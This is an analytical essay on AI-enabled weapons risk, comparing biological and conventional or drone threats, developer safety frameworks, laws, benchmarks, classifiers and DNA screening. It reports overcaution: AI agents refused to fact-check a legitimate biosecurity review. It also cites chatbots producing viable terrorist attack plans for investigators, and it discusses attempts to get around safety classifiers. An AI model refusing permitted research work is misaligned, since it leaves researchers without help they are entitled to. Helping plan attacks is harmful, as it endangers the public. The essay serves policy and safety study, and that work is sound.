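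Organised groups have more people, money and time. In biology, Bajema and Zarka think AI gives the greatest uplift to "mid-level" actors such as scientists who don't know how to weaponise an agent, which is a fair description of some of Aum Shinrikyo's members. (Elsewhere in the same report, they say states stand to gain most.) A group like Aum could benefit from help at several stages and would have the staff to act on it.

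Armed groups that already have conventional weapons can use AI's help immediately. Brobst imagines militants who capture a heavy machine gun none of them can operate, then learn to use it from an AI translation of the manual. Former Boko Haram members have described asking chatbots similar questions. For a group in this position, most of the remaining difficulty is in planning attacks and hitting targets.

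Trained specialists are the people most able to make a biological agent, and almost none of them want to use one as a weapon. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. AI could still make the rare specialist who does want to attack more dangerous. Someone who can already produce an agent is more likely to be stuck on weaponisation or delivery, so help with those steps would matter more to them than to a novice.

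States can already make and deliver most kinds of weapons, so AI mainly helps them work faster and design better weapons. Bajema and Zarka expect states to benefit because they have experts, private data and money for specialised models, although rivalry between departments and a shortage of people who understand both AI and weapons may slow them down. They also see governments' interest in biological weapons shifting from battlefield use towards covert, targeted or deniable operations. AI could therefore help a state's weapons programme a great deal without making mass casualties much more likely.

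For biological weapons, the bottleneck tends to come later in the process for more capable attackers. A novice can't produce the agent, a specialist may not know how to use it as a weapon, and a state mostly has to decide whether to do so. A safeguard designed around one of these attackers might do little to stop the others.

### The case for putting the making of the agent first

The best argument for this position is the scale of the harm. Righetti cites an estimate that past epidemics killed about 300,000 people on average. If AI raised the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic of that size by half a percentage point, the expected toll would rise by 1,500 deaths a year. Very few other attacks by small groups could do as much harm, and a contagious agent could do it from a single release.

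Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that the recent AI-designed viruses are a reason to build several layers of defence now, before AI's ability to help with biological weapons becomes undeniable or somebody demonstrates it in an attack. That is sensible if defences take years to build, because the first proof could be an epidemic.

The main weakness is that the severity of an outcome isn't evidence that AI has made it more likely. Skilled scientists with a laboratory made the new viruses, and the only large laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI. Righetti estimates the harm if AI passed certain thresholds, and his 90% range for expected deaths is 1,000 to 305,000 a year. That range is wide enough to include both a modest public health problem and one that would justify very expensive precautions.

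Hersman and Nelson raise a more practical objection. People who now ask a chatbot for help with explosives or poison gas could be practising for a biological attack, and a company that looked only for requests about pandemic agents could miss that early warning.

### The case for putting delivery and conventional attacks first

Supporters of this position argue that slightly improving a common kind of attack can kill more people than greatly improving a very rare one. Brobst notes that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, whereas nobody has yet carried out a nuclear or radiological terrorist attack.

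Fishman adds that weapons can change history without killing huge numbers of people at once, and gives the AK-47 rifle as an example. Terrorists want political effects, and attacking a few well-chosen targets may be enough to achieve them. He also thinks lifting mediocre attackers to competence is as important as making the best ones better. Bajema and Zarka's experts emphasised the opposite. The difference makes sense if he is thinking about software and drones while they are thinking about laboratories.

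The newest evidence for this side comes from *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). Juelich reports that on 18 November the US Government Accountability Office found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. This shows that leading chatbots will still help with conventional plots, at least sometimes, but not how much better the plans were than what an attacker could have come up with alone.

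The strongest objection is that nobody has measured how many more people conventional attackers kill when they use AI, so the size of the "small improvement" is unknown. Righetti's central estimates imply about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year from AI coaching. If conventional terrorists killed 10,000 people a year (a round number for illustration), AI would have to more than double that toll to add as many deaths. But the low end of Righetti's range for coaching is about 1,000 deaths, which a 10% increase in conventional killing would match.

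Brobst and Fishman hold a milder version of this position than some others do. Brobst asks AI companies to give conventional threats "a similar level of importance" to CBRN ones. Fishman says terrorist misuse has to be balanced against "greater risks", including novel biological weapons. Both argue that these threats are neglected, and they could be right even if a pandemic is the larger danger.

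### The case that neither is the bottleneck

Bajema and Zarka make the fullest version of this argument. They argue that people have rarely had both the ability and the intent to attack, even though information about biological weapons has become easier to find over the past three decades. Those who want to kill usually have easier ways to do it. Those who persist still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so help with a design or a flight plan is of limited use. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world had the skills and access to materials for a biological attack.

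In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue from this kind of evidence that imagined AI bioweapons have taken attention away from what states are already doing, such as Russia's use of chloropicrin in Ukraine and the Chinese military's rethinking of biological warfare. They accept that the concerns about AI may be valid, but want a proper threat assessment before those concerns displace existing ones. Their warning about China would need the same kind of assessment.

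Past rarity can mislead because a low rate of attempts looks much like no risk for a long time. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning, written about Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Righetti's baseline implies about one attempt in 130 years by a lone attacker able to make and release a virus. At that rate, there would be about an 83% chance of no such attempt in 25 years. His coaching scenario implies about one attempt in 19 years, which would still leave about a one in four chance of none in 25 years. The record so far is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks but weak evidence about what happens if AI greatly increases the number of capable people.

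This position is closer to the first than its supporters usually admit. If a lack of tacit knowledge and materials stops people from making biological weapons, then production is the bottleneck, and the two positions disagree only about whether AI can help people past it. Brent and McKelvey think it already can, while Bajema and Zarka think it mostly can't yet. A person who accepts "neither" today could switch to the first position after one convincing laboratory trial.

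Intent is different because it limits every kind of attack. By itself, it doesn't favour design or delivery, but it favours conventional weapons, which more attackers have shown they want to use.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

| Disagreement | Kind | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI get novices through the laboratory work? | Fact | Larger trials with current models |
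| Does AI make conventional attacks deadlier? | Fact | Comparing similar attacks with and without AI |
| How many capable people would attack? | Fact, though very hard to observe | Long records of plots, including abandoned ones |
| How should a rare pandemic count against frequent smaller attacks? | Weighing | No experiment could settle it |
| How far should anyone act on a probability that is mostly guesswork? | Some of both | Better records of forecasters' accuracy |

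Evidence on the factual questions arrives slowly. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) says AI's help in biology is hard to measure because the data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place and much depends on tacit knowledge. Records of plots may also get worse. Arnold and Mauroni report that the US government stopped funding START's database of CBRN plots in 2024, and the team still collects data but can't afford to maintain the database.

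Predictions could help, since they leave less room to reinterpret events later. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. But they concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so they won't show whether a conventional attack was more likely to come first.

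People who agree on all the facts could still rank the risks differently. Suppose one programme would remove a 1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills a million people, and another would prevent 5,000 deaths from conventional attacks every year. The first prevents 10,000 expected deaths a year, twice as many as the second. But there is about a 78% chance that no such pandemic would happen over 25 years even without the first programme. In that case, the first programme would have saved nobody over that period, while the second would have saved 125,000 people.

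People who judge by expected deaths will choose the first programme, and those who think a pandemic could also bring down governments or economies will prefer it even more strongly. Others will choose the second because they want to be reasonably sure of saving someone, or because they don't trust the 1%. That doubt is partly about a matter of fact. If the true figure were 0.1%, the first programme would prevent only 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the second would be better on both expected deaths and the chance of saving someone.

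Precautions against rare catastrophes can also do harm. Bergen attributes the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely to fear of terrorists with mass-casualty weapons. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. Safeguards on a chatbot do far less harm than a war, so the comparison is a weak argument against them, but it is a stronger argument against treating the worst imaginable case as sufficient reason for any response. Righetti similarly thinks the risk in his scenarios "demands action, but not overreaction", and that preventing even tens of thousands of expected deaths a year has to compete with other public health priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics.

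## Where do safeguards and evaluations look now, and where should they look?

Companies and governments have to decide where to put safeguards while these disagreements remain unsettled. The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two weapons thresholds, for chemical and biological weapons only. A model meets the first, which concerns known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It meets the second, which concerns new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse, if it could replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team. The second threshold covers every stage from designing the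 agent to disseminating it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards once a model gives novices meaningful help to "create known biological or chemical threats". The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws, defines the risk more broadly, covering all CBRN weapons from design and acquisition to release and use. But its tier for novices still refers only to creating threats, and it mentions deployment only in the highest tier, as an example of what a model might do by itself. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, so the narrower wording probably matters more in practice.

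Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers help with the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a CBRN threat. A model reaches the framework's main threshold, regardless of stage, by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold for significant but less than severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan say the aim is to spot less extreme risks sooner (*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025, later updated).

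| Developer | Weapons | Stages in the definition of the risk | Stages in the threshold for less skilled users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological | Making or obtaining, then deploying | The same |
| OpenAI | CBRN, with safeguards mainly for chemical and biological | Design to use | Creating |
| Google | CBRN | Development, preparation and execution | None named |

Google's wording comes closest to measuring expected harm. It would cover help that tripled an attack's casualties without making success more likely, which a threshold about creating weapons would exclude. The harm estimate depends heavily on the scenarios Google uses, and the framework doesn't describe them.

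A threshold can include "deploy" without anyone testing for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the company's tests for known weapons: the planning trial on acquiring a biological weapon, long conversations with biosecurity experts, virology tasks, and questions about laboratory work. None is specifically about deployment. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for chemical weapons too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Hersman and Nelson's objection applies here, since skill with viruses is a poor guide to skill with nerve agents.

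Anthropic leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons because it thinks knowledge speeds up chemical and biological work far more, while access to materials limits the other two. It still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. It is sensible to choose based on where AI can help, though attackers may face their largest obstacle elsewhere.

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for conventional weapons. Anthropic's policy mentions weapons development as a field in which automated research could threaten international security, but for now the company tests only for automated AI research. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By comparison,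 the drone strikes on Kalogi in Sudan, among the deadliest on record, killed 114 people.

OpenAI's governance framework uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths in one incident, which Kalogi's death toll exceeds. It too omits conventional weapons, so the size of the harm can't be the only reason for leaving them out.

### Classifiers and trusted users

Anthropic's main protection against biological misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The company pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for finding a general way around them, and more than 100 people a month have been trying.

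Anthropic designed this defence on the assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over a project lasting months. If that is right, the classifiers have many chances to interrupt, and a trick that works only briefly isn't much use to an attacker.

The classifiers also block some scientists who have good reasons for asking, so Anthropic exempts users it has vetted. In February 2026 one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Government staff with the right security clearances could use a separate version of Claude without the classifiers. Since November 2025 Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, instead of to the whole organisation.

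The older classifiers aimed mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can no longer rule out that its newest models would help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it launched Claude Fable 5 with limits on a much wider range of biology. These limits protect against misuse by more people but also interfere with more legitimate work.

In 2026 Anthropic also added classifiers for weapons development and explosives. Its policy sets no capability threshold for either area, so outsiders can't tell how capable a model would have to be before the company considered those classifiers essential.

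### The laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The law covers the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This includes incidents in which a model gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon.

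SB 53 also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder or assault if a person did it. The law might therefore cover a model that attacked a crowd with a drone on its own, but it probably wouldn't cover one that helped a person write the drone's guidance software.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, referred to the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

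The broadest wording is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its CBRN category covers design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use, and OpenAI's governance framework repeats that list. Developers who follow the code are also expected to look for other large-scale risks, so a company could choose to include conventional attacks.

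The text of all three laws and codes therefore covers the delivery of CBRN weapons. None of them has a separate category for helping a person carry out a conventional attack, and none requires a specific test of delivery. Companies still largely decide what to test.

### What the benchmarks measure

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the research on benchmarks, human trials, DNA screening and company frameworks. It focuses mainly on what biosecurity evaluations of AI measure, and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

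The trials with novices showed that a lot can go wrong just between getting a good answer and finishing a laboratory task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives three reasons why it is hard to judge real-world danger from high test scores: nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and the tests have to use harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

Benchmarks also become uninformative once every model does well on them. Human experts average 22% on a virology test with images, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% and even an older model with weaker protections scored 40%. Anthropic now reports that test only to show the trend, because beating the experts no longer separates models that need strong safeguards from those that don't.

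Evidence also reaches policymakers late. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, one of whom pointed out that research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

Safeguards can also slow down research on making AI safer, as they did with Turner's review. He asked a group of AI agents to check his draft against its sources, but nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject. The safeguards had no way to detect the purpose of his work, and he finished the checking by hand.

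### Physical controls

Some safeguards don't depend on the AI model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting considered such checks among the most practical measures, because a digital design has to become a physical object when the DNA is made.

US screening rules mainly cover federally funded research. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends extending them to private orders, verifying customers and licensing sensitive laboratory equipment. It also warns that badly designed rules could slow medical research. The European Commission proposed binding screening rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

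Controls on other materials are older. International inspectors track fissile material in most countries, and the treaty banning chemical weapons requires governments to declare certain chemicals and accept inspections. In the EU, members of the public need a licence to buy some of the chemicals used to make explosives, and sellers must report suspicious purchases.

Detection and medical care are at the other end of the chain. The US BioWatch programme samples city air for biological agents, but naturally occurring microbes have often set it off, and the false alarms undermined trust in it. The Belfer Center says public health systems often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread, and proposes more testing of wastewater and air, along with genetic sequencing. Vaccines, antidotes and hospital capacity reduce the number of people an attack kills, though they don't prevent the attack.

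The main downstream controls on drones are export restrictions, aviation rules and counter-drone defences. Export restrictions cover sales of military drones and some of their components. American and European aviation rules require many drones to broadcast their identity and position, which helps the police tell ordinary flights from suspicious ones. In December 2025 the US Congress let trained state and local police stop threatening drones, which only a few federal agencies could do before.

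Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but no binding treaty on them is in force. Secretary-General António Guterres called for one by 2026, and the UN expert group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few countries that want these weapons can hold up an agreement.

A treaty limiting the mass production of autonomous weapons would bind governments and not terrorists, but it could still help prevent terrorism. A small group would find it much easier to obtain a large autonomous swarm if armies were buying such weapons by the million.

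### Why the best place may not be the bottleneck

Mathematically, safeguards don't have to go at the bottleneck, though it seems the natural place for them. In the invented chain from earlier, stage A was the bottleneck with a chance of 0.1, while B had 0.5 and C had 0.8, for a total of 0.04.

A safeguard lowers an attacker's chance of success at a stage. Cutting the chance at A from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the total, and so does cutting the chance at C from 0.8 to 0.4. Since halving the chance at any stage has the same effect, the best place for a safeguard is the stage where the chance is easiest to halve. That may well be a stage where attackers are now likely to succeed, if nobody has tried very hard to stop them there.

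Chatbot safeguards can only remove the help that AI adds, while physical controls also work against people who never used AI. Suppose AI doubles the chance at A, which raises the total to 0.08. A perfect filter brings the total back to 0.04, and so does a physical control that halves the chance at C. Using both brings it down to 0.02.

Filters wrongly block far fewer people when they cover narrow subjects with few legitimate uses. Suppose a million people ask about a subject and ten of them mean harm. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will stop nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If only a thousand innocent people ask about the subject, the same filter blocks ten of them.

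Safeguards also work better when a harmful request looks different from a harmless one. When the two look alike, a company can check the person instead of the request, as Anthropic does before granting exemptions and DNA suppliers do with their customers. These checks take time and shut out some people who have no institution to vouch for them.

Open-weight models reduce the value of any safeguard on a closed model. If half of all attackers would switch to an open model that was just as good, a perfect filter on the closed one would remove only half of the added risk. If the open model is worse, the filter also reduces the help available to those who switch, at least until open models catch up.

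When Google decides whether to release a model, it considers the extra risk likely to be low if another company already offers a similar model with weaker protections. That reasoning is correct for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard. Anthropic has a similar difficulty, and says it can't commit to following its own recommendations for the whole industry unless competitors do the same.

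### Biology and drone software compared

In biology, safeguards against novices meet these tests fairly well. An untrained person who wants step-by-step help making a known dangerous virus is asking for something few others need. The project takes a long time, so a filter has many chances to stop it. For contagious agents, production is also the hardest stage for most attackers, so in this case the bottleneck is a good place for a safeguard.

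The same filters are less useful with experts and block more legitimate research. The biology cases Anthropic investigated showed that a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask identical questions. Checking who users are makes more sense for this group, although it won't stop a government that vouches for its own scientists.

DNA screening applies whichever AI model a person used, even an open-weight one. It also adds little work for most customers, because few order anything dangerous. It is probably a better investment than making chatbots refuse an even wider range of biology questions, though the two work best together.

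*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a new RAND report that makes a similar case for using several layers of safeguards. The report proposes nine measures, including limiting access to sensitive information and materials, detecting misuse, and deterring attackers. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, suggests tiered access to the most dangerous biological data so that legitimate scientists can still use it. The report also treats good public health as a deterrent, since an attack that would achieve little is less tempting. Preparedness could then lower expected harm by reducing both the number of attempts and the casualties from each successful attack.

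Filters work less well for drone software. The code that keeps a camera on a moving cyclist has much in common with the code that steers a weapon towards a vehicle, and far more people want it for filming. A filter broad enough to stop most attackers would also block hobbyists, farmers and rescue teams. It would have fewer chances to catch an attacker, too, because software can be finished in far fewer sessions than a laboratory project and then runs without the model that wrote it.

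Open-weight models are also a bigger problem for some drone tasks than for others. Kimi K3 was far behind Claude Opus 5 in the simulated strike test but much closer in dropping a payload near a slowly moving target. A filter on the best closed models would deny attackers a lot of help with the strike task and less with the payload drop.

Requests for software that selects people as targets or detonates a charge without anyone's approval are easier to recognise. Few civilians need such software, so a narrow filter on those functions would inconvenience hardly anyone. Requests for help with purchasing are harder to judge. Anthropic found that each request from the Russian purchasing manager looked mundane by itself, and only the whole pattern revealed what he was doing.

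The best way to prevent a drone attack by a lone attacker may be to stop them from getting explosives. Better flight software doesn't help an attacker get them. Millions of people fly drones but very few need explosives, so suspicious purchases of explosives are much easier to notice. This approach works less well against armed groups that already have munitions. Export controls and counter-drone defences matter more for those groups, and the defences also work against drones with human pilots.

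### Should conventional threats have equal standing?

Brobst wants AI companies to treat conventional threats as about as important as CBRN ones. The case is strongest for explosives and attack planning, because people have already used chatbots for both, and refusing requests for help with a mass shooting would block little legitimate use. Companies would sometimes refuse novelists and historians, but that would do little harm.

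Risks that are equally important may not need the same safeguards. Conventional attacks rarely cause the kind of damage that AI companies wrote their strictest rules to prevent, and nobody has measured how much deadlier AI makes these attacks. If companies spread their existing safety staff evenly across every kind of weapon, they could weaken the biological safeguards, which protect against a far larger worst case.

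As a compromise, companies could cover conventional attacks with a tier like Google's lower threshold, which applies lighter measures to CBRN attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. They would then have to say in advance what level of help would worry them, test for it and publish the result. At present, a company's framework doesn't require it to explain why it adds or removes a classifier for explosives.

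### Should evaluators test the whole chain?

The other main proposal is to test models on complete attacks instead of separate steps. Anthropic's thresholds cover deployment, and OpenAI and Google include use or execution in their definitions of the risk. Testing only the earlier stages therefore leaves out part of the danger each company describes. A model that gave modest help at every stage could also pass each separate test while adding a lot of risk overall.

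The objection is that a realistic test of a whole attack could teach people how to carry one out. Evaluators would need a complete plan to mark the answers against, and the results would show which steps still cause trouble. Thieves could steal both, or careless staff could leak them. An attacker might learn where to concentrate even from a summary.

The Federation of American Scientists' report suggests publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. This reduces the danger but makes the results harder to check, and outsiders already have to take much on trust. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for instance, leaves out several passages for public safety.

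A test is also worth its risks only if the result could change a decision. Anthropic didn't repeat its planning trial on Claude Opus 4.6, because it was going to give that model the stronger protections anyway. It saves such trials for weaker models when it is unsure whether they need those protections. By the same reasoning, there is little point in building a dangerous test of a full biological attack to justify safeguards a company has already adopted.

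How much a whole-chain test would add depends on the weapon. With a contagious agent, infected people do most of the spreading, so a test of delivery would reveal little about the risk, and attackers could learn a lot from it. Delivery matters far more for chemical and non-contagious biological weapons, and government laboratories are the right place to study it because they can keep the methods and results secret. Written exercises like the one by Amazon and Nemesys, in which experts score plans that nobody carries out, can cover the rest of the chain. For conventional drones, Anthropic has shown that a company can test the last stage in a simulator and publish the scores without releasing the software.
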